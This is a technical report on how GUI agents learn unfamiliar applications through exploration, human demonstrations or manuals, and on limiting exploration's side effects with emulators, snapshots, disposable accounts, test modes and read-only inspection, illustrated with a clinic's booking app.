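Two groups of researchers who build exploring agents warn about side effects in general terms, without giving figures. Han and colleagues write that incorrect actions may cause unintended changes in an application, especially outside controlled research. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a study of how to train agents to explore, adds that agents with better exploration skills could interact with their surroundings in unexpected ways, and recommends permission controls, monitoring and human oversight.

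The table shows what researchers count instead in five works on exploration. An "activity" is the part of an Android application that provides the screen for one function, such as an email application's inbox.

| Work | Exploration | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AppAgent | Up to 40 steps per run, in ten applications | Success, progress and number of steps in later tasks |
| Nica and colleagues | 2,000 actions per run, in a private copy of GitLab | Distinct functions seen, and distinct functions used per step |
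| Zhao and colleagues | 20 Android applications | Share of activities reached, and the cost of using language models |
| Lin and colleagues | More than 50,000 recorded tasks on phones and desktops | Accuracy of the trained model, and the size, variety and cost of the dataset |
| Han and colleagues | 20 live applications, compared after 600 steps in each | Distinct screens and activities reached, and coverage of benchmark tasks |

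None of these measures counts the records, settings or messages that the agents left behind. The closest figure is the 43 clicks in *ScreenSearch* that opened something outside the application, but that figure would not include a setting changed inside the application.

The way explorers store their findings makes such a count harder. To avoid revisiting pages, Zhao and colleagues merge screens that have the same elements, ignoring differences in text, scrolling position and whether an item is selected. A settings page with a switch on and the same page with it off would probably become one entry in the map. Their system also labels an action "ineffective" if the interface doesn't change. If the system compares only the merged entries, it could give this label to an action that changed a setting. Han and colleagues also merge similar screens, based on how much the screens' lists of controls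 overlap and whether a model classifies them as matching.

The raw recordings still contain the changes, so researchers who have the recordings could go back and count the changes. Outsiders often can't, because publishing the recordings could expose private data. Han and colleagues withhold their raw exploration logs and screenshots partly for this reason. Counting would be easier in the GitLab benchmark, where researchers control the server and could compare its projects, users and settings before and after a run.

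For now, we can only roughly estimate how often an exploring agent could change something. Typing made up 9.19% of GUI-ReWalk's actions on phones. If phone recordings are about as long as the overall average of 22.5 steps, each contains about two pieces of typed text, but Lin and colleagues do not report how many of these the system saved.

Even a low rate of lasting changes would add up over a long run. Zhao and colleagues estimate that exploring an application thoroughly takes at least 1,000 steps. If one step in 200 left a lasting change, a 1,000-step run would leave five, and at one in 20 it would leave 50. The owner of a real account would need to know which rate is closer to the truth, but the published measures do not show this.

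## Choosing between exploration, a human demonstration and the manual

A developer can avoid the side effects of exploration by giving the agent a demonstration or the manual instead. Exploration is worth its side effects only if it helps the agent more than these alternatives would, and experiments have produced conflicting results about whether it helps at all.

### AppAgent: 45 tasks in 2023

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested AppAgent, then running on GPT-4, with notes from three sources. The agent attempted 45 tasks in nine phone applications, and any task it did not finish within 10 steps counted as a failure.

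| Notes | Success rate | Tasks completed | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 22 of 45 | 35–63% |
| From the agent's own exploration | 73.3% | 33 of 45 | 59–84% |
| From watching a person | 84.4% | 38 of 45 | 71–92% |
| Written by hand | 95.6% | 43 of 45 | 85–99% |

The task counts and ranges were calculated from the published percentages. Each range is a 95% confidence interval that assumes the 45 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks.

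The 11-task gain from exploration is probably real. If the notes made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only two or three times in a hundred.

The five-task gap in the table is too small to show that demonstrations work better than exploration. The evidence for demonstrations would be strongest if they had turned five failures into successes and no successes into failures. Even then, if each of those five tasks were equally likely to favour either method, all five would favour the same method one time in 16. On a second measure, which gave partial credit for ending on a page close to the goal, exploration scored higher, at 5.1 against 4.7.

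Zhang and colleagues describe the results of exploration as comparable to those of hand-written notes. This seems generous, since the ten-task gap between them is almost as large as the gap between exploring and having no notes. The hand-written notes were tailored to this particular agent and meant as an upper limit for the comparison, so their 95.6% success rate is not an estimate of how well an agent would do with an ordinary vendor's manual.

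### DroidTool: 335 tasks in 2026

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published a similar comparison in their paper on DroidTool, a system that writes small programs for phone agents to use. The agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and did 335 tasks in 29 applications, three times each. One agent had no notes from exploration, and another had a guide to each application that it had written after a few set practice routines.

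| Benchmark | Tasks | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 69.83% ± 2.59 | 66.67% ± 5.27 |
| B-MoCA | 119 | 78.71% ± 1.75 | 76.19% ± 2.43 |
| MobileSafetyBench | 100 | 75.67% ± 2.08 | 71.33% ± 2.31 |
| All | 335 | 74.73% ± 0.62 | 71.44% ± 3.33 |

The figures after "±" are standard deviations across the three runs. Overall, the agent with notes completed about 11 fewer tasks out of 335.

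With only three runs each and a spread this large, a 95% interval for the effect of the notes runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5. The notes may have done some harm, made no difference or helped a little, but a gain of 24 points, like AppAgent's, does not fit these results.

Lee and colleagues gave all the agents, including the one without notes, some hand-written tips, such as how to reach a particular filter in the photo editor Snapseed and which button edits a note in the note-taking application Joplin. The exploration notes therefore had less to add. Lee and colleagues also excluded tasks in Instagram and Walmart's application, which depend on remote servers, so the results may not carry over to an application like the clinic's.

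The notes helped with some tasks. For example, a written procedure for creating a note in the text editor Markor let the agent finish a task it often failed without notes. But on the 50 high-risk tasks in MobileSafetyBench, where the agent should often refuse or ask for consent, the safety score fell from 68.67% to 64.00%, while the score for carrying out the task rose from 20% to 22%. The drop in safety is about seven of 150 attempts, which could be chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent that is better at carrying out procedures may handle unsafe requests less appropriately.

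### Does familiarity explain the difference?

*OSExpert* reports that existing agents complete at most about 10% of long tasks in professional software, while its exploring agent completes about 30%. In GIMP, the exploring agent completed 33% of the long tasks and the best competing agent completed 6%. In the office suite LibreOffice, the figures were 31% and 8%.

Besides the difference in notes, the exploring agent had a small model, trained on the skills it had found, that planned a whole task at once. The researchers ran the exploration only once per application and then tested the result three times, so the small spread they report does not include variation from one exploration to another.

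The mixed results do not fit the idea that exploration helps most in applications the model does not know. If it did, AppAgent should have gained little, because its nine applications included Gmail, YouTube and Spotify. The agents in Lee and colleagues' tests should have gained at least as much, because their applications ranged from Clock and Contacts to a small recipe manager called Broccoli. Instead, AppAgent gained more than they did.

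*OSExpert* allows a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar applications within one experiment. GIMP and LibreOffice also appear in OSWorld, so they were probably in the models' training data. Tableau Public is rare in training data, and the researchers gave MiniWord, their own text editor, an unusual layout.

| Application | Probably familiar? | Same base model alone | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
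| GIMP | Yes | 0% | 33% |
| LibreOffice | Yes | 0% | 29% |
| Tableau Public | No | 0% | 25% |
| MiniWord | No | 0% | 37% |

The average gain is 31 points for both pairs, so familiarity does not predict gains here either. This is a weak test, though, because the two pairs had different kinds of tasks, and a model that scores 0% everywhere may have no useful knowledge of GIMP.

A more likely explanation is that the older and smaller models could not navigate a screen, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly could. With a limit of 10 steps, AppAgent's successful tasks took 6.9 steps on average without notes and 4.4 with notes from exploration. Notes did not reduce the newer agent's step count, which was 8.13 without them and 8.31 with them. Its remaining failures probably had causes other than poor navigation.

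The format of the notes may also have mattered. AppAgent received only the entries for the controls on its current screen, while the newer agent had the whole guide for the application at every step. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same notes and tasks to an old model and a new one.

### Notes written by agents and notes written by people

Studies of agents that do work other than operating screens also find that notes written by people tend to work better than notes agents write for themselves. These notes, usually called skills, are procedures that an agent reads before a task. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that an agent wrote for itself lowered success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points in all three set-ups, while skills prepared by people raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

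*Skill∞* (2026) found the same order on that benchmark with the model GPT-6 Luna, which scored 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with self-written skills and 56.4% with human-written ones. Its own method, which automatically improves the skills over repeated rounds, reached 60.7%. On another benchmark, *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that self-written skills helped, but less than human-written ones.

An agent's first draft of its notes may therefore be worse than no notes. Revision can fix this, but if the agent revises them by running the procedures again, it repeats their side effects.

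There is less evidence on ordinary manuals. The agents that Yoon and colleagues trained on manual material learned shortcuts they had previously missed, as in the spreadsheet task described earlier. Lee and colleagues' best agent completed 79.20% of tasks using programs that a model had written from human-written documents on how each application stores its data. The programs also let the agent work without the screen, so the gain does not come from the documentation alone.

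### Teaching by demonstration

When AppAgent learns from a person, it records only the controls and actions that the person uses. Later methods differ in how closely the agent follows the recording. The agent in *Instruction Agent* (2025) strictly follows the steps of a single expert demonstration, which suits a user who wants a task done in one particular way. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) turns a single recording into general guidance for variants of the task and changed layouts.

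*UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, divides the recorded demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal, a test for completion and a description of the actions without screen coordinates. The agent sees detailed steps only for the current subtask. If those steps do not match the live screen, it follows the screen.

On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised *UI-Mate*'s success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%, or from about 6 tasks to about 12. Each demonstration was a successful run by a stronger agent on the same task, so the result shows that the agent can follow a worked answer, but not that it learned the application. Tencent's researchers also collected human recordings of related tasks for another 45 targets. These would test learning better, but the researchers did not use them in their main results.

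Phone agents show similar gains. In *LearnAct* (2025), demonstrations raised the online success of a small model, UI-TARS-7B-SFT, from 18.1% to 32.8%. In offline tests, gains were far larger in some applications, such as the travel application CityMapper, where accuracy rose from 14.1% to 69.4%.

*Work2Skill* (2026) tested whether stronger models benefit too. The study recorded people doing 350 desktop tasks, and an agent wrote a skill from each recording. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then used the skills on the same tasks. All four improved, by 4.67 to 10.54 points on a benchmark of personal office work and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on tasks from OSWorld.

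A demonstration can help a strong model because some of the information it needs is not in the application. *Work2Skill* gives the example of the request "submit my reimbursement", which does not specify the portal, the receipts to attach or what to check first. An agent could explore an expenses portal without learning that a particular office attaches the receipts as a single file.

Ordinary users can now also teach agents by recording demonstrations. *Work2Skill* lists OpenAI's Record & Replay and Claude's Record a skill as products that support this. Tencent's UI-Mate App records a demonstration on the user's own desktop and later runs the agent there.

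### Learning from a recording of exploration

An agent can also learn from exploration by a person or another program. For *GUI-Xplore*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 115 hours of video of 312 phone applications. An automatic tool explored 207 of them, and paid workers explored the other 105 on cloud-based devices. The aim was to visit as many pages as possible, without a particular task.

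Their system, Xplore-Agent, turns a video into a map in three steps:

1. It picks out the frames where an action begins or ends, by looking for sudden changes in brightness.
2. One model describes the controls on each screen and works out which action led to the next.
3. Another model groups screens with the same function, and the groups and the actions that link them form a map. A language model answers questions from this map.

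Sun and colleagues tested Xplore-Agent on 500 operations in 20 applications, leaving out any action sequence that appeared in the videos it had. It chose the right step 30.39% of the time, compared with 15.80% for the best competing method. The competing methods did not have the videos and used different models, so the gap cannot be attributed to exploration alone. The rate is also too low for practical use, because an agent that is right 30% of the time would get five steps in a row right only about once in 400 attempts.

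The approach is still a good way to limit side effects, because one exploration can teach any number of agents. Any changes the workers made affected only the accounts and devices they used. Sun and colleagues mention privacy concerns about collecting such videos. A video of an older version may also not match the current application.

### What each way of teaching changes

| Way of teaching | Changes while teaching | What the agent may miss | Private data |
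|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Whatever the agent changes | Functions it did not reach | Screenshots of any record it opens |
| Demonstration | Only what the person changes | Anything off the demonstrated path | Records on screen, and possibly typed text |
| Manual | None | Whatever is missing or out of date | Normally none |
| Video of someone else's exploration | None in the owner's account | Differences between versions | Data of whoever made the video |

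A demonstration can avoid side effects if the person records real work. The receptionist can text a reminder that is due anyway, whereas an exploring agent would have to send the patient an extra one to learn the same thing. Turning the recording into notes need not have side effects either. In *Work2Skill*, the agent that writes the skills does not run them, though this also leaves them untested.

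The receptionist's recording would show a reminder going out to a patient with a mobile number, but not the window that appears when a patient has only a landline. The agent would first encounter that window during a real task, so a demonstration can postpone trial and error instead of preventing it.

Recordings also capture things the agent doesn't need to learn. *Work2Skill* saves video, images and a log of key presses, so a password typed during a demonstration could end up in the files unless the recorder hides it. In the clinic, any patient names on the calendar would be in the video. A receptionist can limit what is captured by logging in before she starts recording and opening only the record she needs.

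Reading a manual changes nothing in the application, and a manual can explain consequences that no screen shows, such as a text message sent to the patient whenever someone moves an appointment. But small applications often have poor manuals, and vendors may not update them after a redesign. The agent can detect some outdated instructions by checking that the labels in the manual still appear on screen, but this won't reveal whether a button with an unchanged label now does something else.

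### A rule for choosing

The developer can choose function by function, in this order:

1. **Test the agent without notes** on a few typical tasks, somewhere mistakes do no harm. If it already does well, skip the teaching.
2. **Leave out functions that the job does not need.** The agent then has no reason to learn them.
3. **Use the manual** for the remaining functions, after checking it against the screen.
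4. **Use a demonstration** where the manual falls short and a wrong press would be permanent or affect other people. Record it when the work is due anyway.
5. **Explore** the functions that remain, but only in a test copy or test account. If there is none, record a demonstration.

Suppose the clinic's agent, whose job is to manage appointments and send reminders, does poorly in the first test. It can read the help pages and look at the screen to learn most of the 42 controls that only navigate or display information.

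Of the 12 controls whose changes somebody can reverse, three affect only the tablet. The agent doesn't need to change the alert sound or the text size, and it can try saved filters on a spare tablet. The other nine change the clinic's account. If the provider offers a test clinic, the agent can explore them there. Otherwise, the receptionist can record herself moving an appointment or marking a patient as arrived during a normal morning. Opening hours and the wording of reminders rarely change, so she can handle those herself.

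The six controls with permanent effects need the most care. The receptionist can record a reminder, a deposit and the publication of free slots when each is due. The three recordings will take her about six minutes if each takes two, the average for the office tasks in *Work2Skill*. The agent has no need to message all patients, delete records or discard drafts, so its notes should include an instruction to stop and ask her if a task seems to require one of these.

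## Choosing where to explore: emulators, snapshots and disposable accounts

After deciding that the agent must explore some functions, the developer chooses where. The clinic's developer could run the booking application on a copy of the tablet, log in to an account that contains no real patients, or do both. The separate account matters more here because the booking application keeps its data with the provider, so an agent logged in to the clinic's real account could change appointments even from a copy of the tablet. The copy protects only the tablet itself.

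### What a reset, an emulator and a snapshot restore

Resetting an application means clearing the data it keeps on the device, or deleting and reinstalling it. On the clinic's tablet, this would remove the saved filters, the unsent drafts and the login. It would not turn off airplane mode, which is an Android setting, or delete any file the agent had exported to the downloads folder. Closing and reopening the application undoes even less, since most applications save their settings.

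An emulator has its own storage and settings, so changing a setting there affects no real phone. But Google's Android Developers documentation explains that the standard emulator saves a snapshot when it closes and loads it at the next start. If an agent turns on airplane mode, it will still be on when the developer next opens the emulator. For a clean start, the developer has to save a separate snapshot before exploration and load that one every time. That snapshot stops working if the emulator's system image or configuration changes. The Android Open Source Project's *Cuttlefish* page recommends the same practice for another virtual Android device.

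A snapshot restores more than a reset does. According to *TClone* (2026), which describes a system for copying running desktops, virtual machine snapshots save the disk and can also save the memory, so open windows and half-typed forms come back too. However, *OS-Wizard* reports that its virtual machine software could not reliably restore the state of the virtual graphics card, so the developers had to use a different kind of virtual display.

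None of these methods copies or restores the data on the provider's servers. A copy of a device can make exploration look safer than it is, because a full snapshot includes the user's credentials, which *TClone* lists among the contents of a personal workspace. An agent in a copy of the receptionist's tablet is therefore logged in as the receptionist, and any appointments it moves are real.

The standard Android emulator has no connection to a mobile network, so a text that an application sends through the phone itself never reaches anyone. But the clinic's tablet sends reminders by asking the provider's computers to text the patient, so the patient would get the text even if the request came from an emulator. If the developer saved a snapshot while the tablet was offline and a reminder was waiting to go out, the application may also send that reminder again after every load.

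Restoring a device also cannot unsend a message. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that a second action can offset, such as a mistaken notice followed by a cancellation, from actions that nothing can restore, such as a completed financial settlement. The clinic could send a patient a correction, but the patient may already have acted on the first text. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes a phone agent that can return to an earlier screen after an error, but does not claim that it can restore the applications on a physical phone after such an effect. Its developers left purchases and messages out of their unattended tests.

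The provider could restore its own data from a backup, but this would also remove whatever other people had done since the backup. If it returned the clinic's calendar to its state at 9:00, a patient who booked at 9:30 would lose the appointment. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) reports the same problem in a small database. Deleting a table that an agent had added made the database look exactly as it had before, but also erased a row that somebody else had entered in the meantime.

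### How research environments return to a known state

Benchmark developers have the same problem, because every agent has to start from the same point. They solve it by using software whose data they control.

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) uses an emulated Pixel 6 phone with a fixed version of Android and 20 applications. Before each task, a program sets the clock to 15:34 on 15 October 2023 and prepares the data. For a task about sending a text, it empties the phone's message database, lets the agent work, checks whether the right message is there, and empties the database again. A task about deleting calendar events starts with some events the agent should delete and others it should leave alone.

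This works because Rawles and colleagues chose applications that need no login and can store their data on the device. The clinic's application meets neither condition. The fixed clock would also cause trouble, because a tablet set to 2023 would probably reject the provider's security certificate as not yet valid.

Task-specific clean-up also works poorly for exploration. A developer writing clean-up for a texting task knows that the agent will add messages, but an exploring agent could change anything, so restoring the whole device is better.

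*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) restores whole desktop computers. For each task, a configuration file names a virtual machine snapshot, and a program loads it, downloads the necessary files and opens the right windows. Each snapshot takes up gigabytes, so the 369 tasks share snapshots and the program adds the differences. The virtual machine protects the computer it runs on, but its browser can still reach live websites. In one task, the agent has to delete Amazon's cookies, the small files that a site stores in the browser. Reloading the snapshot brings the cookies back, but it would not cancel an order that an agent had placed with Amazon.

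In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the researchers control the servers too. They built working websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a copy of GitLab, from open-source software. Each site and its database sit in a Docker image, a package from which a computer can start any number of identical copies. To reset a site, the researchers delete the running copy and start another, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. The reset undoes any changes an agent has made, such as placing orders or deleting reviews. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes software that runs this reset automatically, so that if one agent rewrites a profile, the next agent still sees the original.

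*Planarian* (2026) combines the two approaches with a snapshot that covers both local and remote state. Restoring it does not rewind the agent's context, so the agent still knows which attempts failed. An exploring agent needs to undo its changes without losing its notes. With an ordinary snapshot, the developer has to store the notes outside the machine, or restoring the snapshot will delete them.

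Most commercial services can't be installed, so researchers have started to rebuild them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses 31 rebuilt services, including email and banking, because live sites change their layouts, block automated visitors and build up histories that nobody can reproduce. *WebHarbor* (2026) covers 153 websites, and *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automatically generated 244 website environments from real web addresses.

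These copies are useful for training and testing agents, but much less useful for finding out what an unfamiliar application does, because whoever builds the copy must already know that. *WebHarbor* rebuilds the parts of a site that a set of tasks requires, and for most of its sites a language model helped write those tasks from its knowledge of common web services. In a copy of the clinic's application made this way, moving an appointment would text the patient only if the builders knew that the real application does so.

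A private copy can also have outside connections that its owner has overlooked, such as a working mail server. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test machines that were meant to be isolated but had live internet access because of a misconfiguration. Before a run, the developer should try to open an outside website and send an email from inside the copy.

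### What it costs to start again

Returning to a known state takes time, and some explorers, such as *OSExpert*, do it before every branch. Suppose an exploration has 300 branches with five stored actions to replay in each, and assume that a restart takes 30 seconds and an action takes 5. The cost is then:

300 × (30 + 5 × 5) = 300 × 55 = 16,500 seconds, or about 4.6 hours

The restarts take 2.5 of those hours, and the total leaves out the new step the agent tries in each branch. With the same assumed timings, one branch for each of the clinic's 60 controls would take 55 minutes, and the 721 points *OSExpert* visited in GIMP would take about 11 hours.

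Snapshots can reduce restart time. According to Android Developers, loading a snapshot is up to 10 times faster than a cold boot (starting from a powered-off state). If the 30-second restart is a cold boot, loading a snapshot would take 3 seconds at best.

| Method | Time per branch (assumed) | 300 branches |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, then replay five actions | 55 seconds | 4.6 hours |
| Load a snapshot of the starting point, then replay five actions | 28 seconds | 2.3 hours |
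| Load a snapshot saved at the branch itself | 3 seconds | 15 minutes |

The last method needs 300 snapshots. At an assumed 2 gigabytes each, they would fill 600 gigabytes.

*OS-Wizard* saves snapshots of selected screens and replays actions only from the nearest one. Without snapshots, the number of replayed actions grows with the square of the menu depth. An explorer that returns to the start before each step of a 16-step path replays 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 actions. *OS-Wizard* snapshots roughly the top fifth of the candidate screens, favouring those that are near the start, that differ a lot from the previous screen, and where actions have tended to succeed.

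Han and colleagues save time in another way. Their explorer keeps a map of the screens it has seen. If it gets lost, it looks for a known path from the home screen and restarts the application only if there is none.

Loading a snapshot saved after a reminder went out also avoids sending the text again, as replaying would. *OS-Wizard* still replays some actions. It compares each resulting screen with the recorded one and retries the step up to ten times if they don't match. This is reasonable for desktop programs, but in the clinic, the screen after sending a reminder might show a new time, fail the comparison and cause the explorer to send the reminder again.

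Slow resets also tempt developers to reset less often. If the developer restores the tablet only after every tenth branch, and the agent turns on airplane mode in the first, the agent's notes on the other nine will be misleading.

### Setting up a disposable account

A disposable account limits changes to records that nobody needs, but it does not undo them. For the clinic, the account would represent a second, fictional clinic with its own calendar, patients and public page.

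The account needs records because an agent can't see most of the application in an empty one, as with the empty GitLab site in Nica and colleagues' benchmark. Ten invented patients, two practitioners and three weeks of appointments would probably be enough for the clinic. One appointment should be cancelled, another should have a deposit due, and one patient should have only a landline, so that the agent sees the window the receptionist's recording missed.

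The records also have to fit together. *OSWorld 2.0* keeps names, dates, amounts and message histories consistent across the services in each task. A test clinic needs the same care on a smaller scale, because the deposit button may not appear unless the patient has an appointment that requires a deposit. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that even AndroidWorld has no automatic check that all its randomly generated starting states make sense, so a person should look through the seeded calendar before the run.

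Made-up patients with names such as "Test Patient 04" are better for the test clinic than an export of the real patient list. With the real list, "message all patients" would reach real patients, and their details would appear in the agent's screenshots. Names like these also let anybody who comes across a record later recognise it as a test.

Every phone number and email address in the account should belong to the tester. AndroidWorld generates random phone numbers for its texting tasks, which is harmless on an emulator, but in a live account a random number may belong to a stranger. If all ten invented patients share the tester's number, "message all patients" sends ten texts to the tester, who can read the exact wording that patients would receive, which the tablet may not show.

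The account should have no payment method, either for patients' deposits or for the clinic's own subscription, so that nothing the agent presses can cost money. A stored company card, for example, could pay for an upgrade. If the provider requires a card for a free trial, a prepaid card with a small balance limits the loss.

The developer should use the account on an emulator or a spare tablet that is not logged in to anything else. Switching accounts on the receptionist's own tablet could delete her unsent drafts, and the agent might switch back to her account.

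A disposable account still affects the provider. The provider's sales staff may phone the invented clinic to welcome it, and the fake patient records stay on the provider's servers until somebody deletes them. Each run also leaves changes behind in the account, so the developer should either create a new account for the next exploration or delete the old records and seed the account again.

### The provider's own test mode

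Some providers offer a test mode, often called a sandbox, that imitates real actions. It may be a separate copy of the service or a setting in an ordinary account. Payment companies commonly have one, with special card numbers that always succeed or always fail. This is better than a disposable account for learning about payments because the agent can follow a charge through to the receipt without moving any money.

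A test mode may cover only part of an application. The clinic's provider might simulate deposits but send real texts, because a different company delivers them. The documentation should list the simulated actions, and the tester can check by manually sending one reminder to a record with their own number. Even simulated texts should go to a number the tester controls, in case the documentation is wrong.

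If test mode is a setting in the account, an agent that presses every control will eventually turn it off. The same buttons would then have real effects, and the only warning might be a coloured banner disappearing. A separate test copy with its own login avoids this, as does blocking the page that contains the switch. Some devices also have a setting that signals that an application is being tested, but this helps only if the application's developer has programmed a response to it.

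### What can get in the way

Many services text a code to the phone number of each new account, and some accept only one account per number or refuse numbers from internet phone services. The tester can buy a prepaid SIM card and enter the code by hand. To avoid repeating this, the tester can save a snapshot just after the first login and start each run from it until the provider ends the session.

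Terms of service may be a bigger obstacle, because some services, especially social networks, forbid accounts under a false name or more than one account per person. A disposable account would break those terms even if the exploration did no damage, and the provider might close the tester's real account if it connects the two. The developer should ask for permission or have the agent learn such applications from the manual and demonstrations instead. Business software is easier, because the clinic is a paying customer and can ask for a test clinic.

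Some applications refuse to run on an emulator. Banking and payment applications often check for one because fraudsters use emulators to run many fake phones. Getting around the check would probably break the terms of service and could lead the provider to treat the tester as a fraudster. A spare phone is the better choice, although it has no snapshots, so the developer has to erase it and set it up again between runs.

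An agent can also explore without an account, which avoids phone verification and false names. When Han and colleagues compared explorers, they started each application freshly installed and, where possible, logged out. A logged-out agent can see much of a video application but only the login page of the clinic's application. Han and colleagues say that automatic exploration largely cannot reach login states and personalised content.

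The last obstacle is that an account may not show every control. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a shop whose owner can change all its contents, while an employee can edit the products but not the customer data. An agent that explores as an employee may never see the controls for customer data, but one that explores as the owner sees every control, including the most dangerous ones. In a disposable account, the agent can have the owner's permissions at little risk, whereas in a real account even a viewer-only login would expose private data.

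A free trial may unlock paid functions for a few weeks, but otherwise the developer has to buy the subscription or leave those functions out of the notes.

### Where the clinic's permanent controls can be tried

The table groups the clinic's six permanent controls by the kind of change they make. The "private copy" column applies when the developer can run the whole application, including its server, as in WebArena, and the copy has no outside connections.

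| Kind of change | Clinic control | Device snapshot | Disposable account | Provider's test mode | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only on the device | Discard unsent drafts | Restores the drafts | Loses only invented drafts, if on a separate device | Loses only invented drafts, if on a separate device | Reset restores the drafts if it includes the device |
| Record on the server | Delete a patient record | No help | Deletes an invented patient | Deletes an invented patient | Reset restores the record |
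| Public information | Publish free slots | No help | Publishes an invented clinic's slots | Depends on the provider | Nobody outside can see the slots |
| Message to one person | Text a reminder | No help | Reaches the tester's phone | Imitated, or reaches the tester's phone | Goes nowhere |
| Message to many people | Message all patients | No help | Reaches the tester's phone many times | Imitated, or reaches the tester's phone | Goes nowhere |
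| Payment | Charge a deposit | No help | Fails without a payment method | Imitated | Imitated or fails |

A device snapshot is the easiest of these to obtain, but it contains the effects of only one of the six controls. The clinic is unlikely to get a private copy of the provider's software, so its realistic choice is an emulator with a snapshot and a disposable account, plus a test mode if the provider has one. With these, the agent can press all six controls without harming a patient.

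An agent exploring in a disposable account may not learn everything about deposits. If the account has no test mode for payments, pressing "charge a deposit" produces an error about a missing payment method, and the agent could wrongly note that the button does not work. The developer should label each note with the type of account it came from, and take the procedure for deposits from a recording of a receptionist charging one.

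Free slots published on the invented clinic's public page may be visible to anyone, so a real patient could book an appointment that nobody will keep. The developer can put "test, do not book" in the clinic's name and withdraw the slots as soon as the run ends.

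## Inspecting the interface without changing anything

An agent can learn a lot about an application by looking at it before pressing anything that matters. In the clinic, the agent would find the 18 state-changing controls this way and learn what most of the others do. Looking first is worthwhile even in a disposable account, because the agent doesn't have to test controls it already understands.

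### A read-only pass in six steps

The steps start with the ones that send no input to the application.

1. **Take a screenshot.** It shows the visible controls, their text and their current state, such as which appointments are cancelled. Anything below the edge of the screen or inside a closed menu is missing, and an icon without text is only a picture.
2. **Read the accessibility tree, or the page source on a website.** The tree adds each control's role, whether it responds to a tap, and a name for each icon if the developer supplied one. The page source can also contain the address to which a form sends its data. Sometimes it includes the text of a warning that the page keeps hidden until somebody presses a button.
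3. **Hover over icons and links.** On a computer, resting the pointer on an icon often brings up a tooltip, which is a small label. Resting it on a link makes most browsers display the link's address, and an address that ends in "/reminders/send" is a good reason to leave the link alone. A tablet normally has no pointer, so the clinic's agent can do this only if the application also runs in a browser.
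4. **Open menus and close them without choosing.** A greyed-out command exists but needs something first, such as a selected appointment. On desktop computers, three dots after a command ("Delete…") usually mean that the program will ask for more information before it acts, but not every developer follows this convention. The agent should close the menu with the Escape key, since a click elsewhere could land on another control.
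5. **Open the list of keyboard shortcuts.** This often reveals commands that the agent has not found in the menus. It also shows which single keys do something. If "d" deletes the selected appointment, an agent that types "Dr Lee" without first clicking in the search box could delete one.
6. **Read the help pages.** Like a manual, these can explain effects that no screen shows. The agent should stay out of the support chat, which may connect it to the provider's staff.

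### What the pass leaves out

After inspecting the interface, the agent will still not know some important things unless the help pages cover them. The provider's server may apply rules that no screen displays, such as a fee for moving an appointment on the day of the visit. In a real booking system, publishing free slots might also email everyone on a waiting list. A deleted patient record may stay in a recycle bin for 30 days or disappear at once, and the button is labeled "Delete" in both cases.

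Many confirmation windows appear only after the agent presses a button, so it can't tell beforehand whether "Charge deposit" opens a window with the amount or charges the card immediately. Even a control that it has watched someone use may behave differently next time, because screens that look similar can differ in hidden ways.

### Icons without names

Step 2 works only if the application's developer has named the icons. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measures how often Android developers do this. It draws on two collections of recorded screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Rico, from 2017, covers more than 9,300 free applications. AndroidControl, from 2024, consists of recordings of people doing tasks.

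Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted an element as needing a description if it had no visible text and was either an image or something the user can operate. The table shows how many of those elements had a description.

| Type of element | Rico (2017) | AndroidControl (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All that need a description | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
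| Text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Tappable graphics without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |

The difference between the columns does not show that developers have improved. AndroidControl's 833 applications were a narrower and probably better-maintained selection, and researchers captured the screens differently for the two collections. The overall figures are also somewhat too low, because some images are decorations that need no description.

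The last row is the most useful for exploration because it leaves out decorations. Even in the newer collection, more than a third of these icons had no name. At that rate, if 20 of the clinic's 60 controls were icons without text, seven or eight would have no name.

Input controls were the least likely to have descriptions, which makes side effects harder to avoid because agents enter data through these controls. Some text fields have a grey hint such as "Phone number" instead of a description, but counting hints raised the newer figure only from 27.21% to 30.99%. Some descriptions are also useless. In Rico, 10.25% of them were placeholders, compared with 1.95% in AndroidControl.

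A high app store rating doesn't help the developer predict any of this. In Rico, coverage was 19.38% for applications rated below 3.5 and 17.61% for those rated above 4.5. The type of application may be a better guide. *Unblind Your Apps* (2020) examined 10,408 Android applications and found that more than 77% had at least one image-based button without a label. Personalization applications were among the worst, with 72% lacking labels on more than 80% of such buttons. In business, finance, transportation and productivity, about 40% of applications lacked labels on fewer than 20%. The clinic's application would belong to this better group, though these figures are at least six years old.

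Benchmark success rates may understate the problem. In AndroidControl, the text-free icons that people tapped during their tasks had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often than the other text-free icons on the same screens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich attribute about 3.5 points of this difference to people's choice of icon within a screen. An agent that explores every control will also encounter the icons that nobody needed for a task, and more of those lack descriptions.

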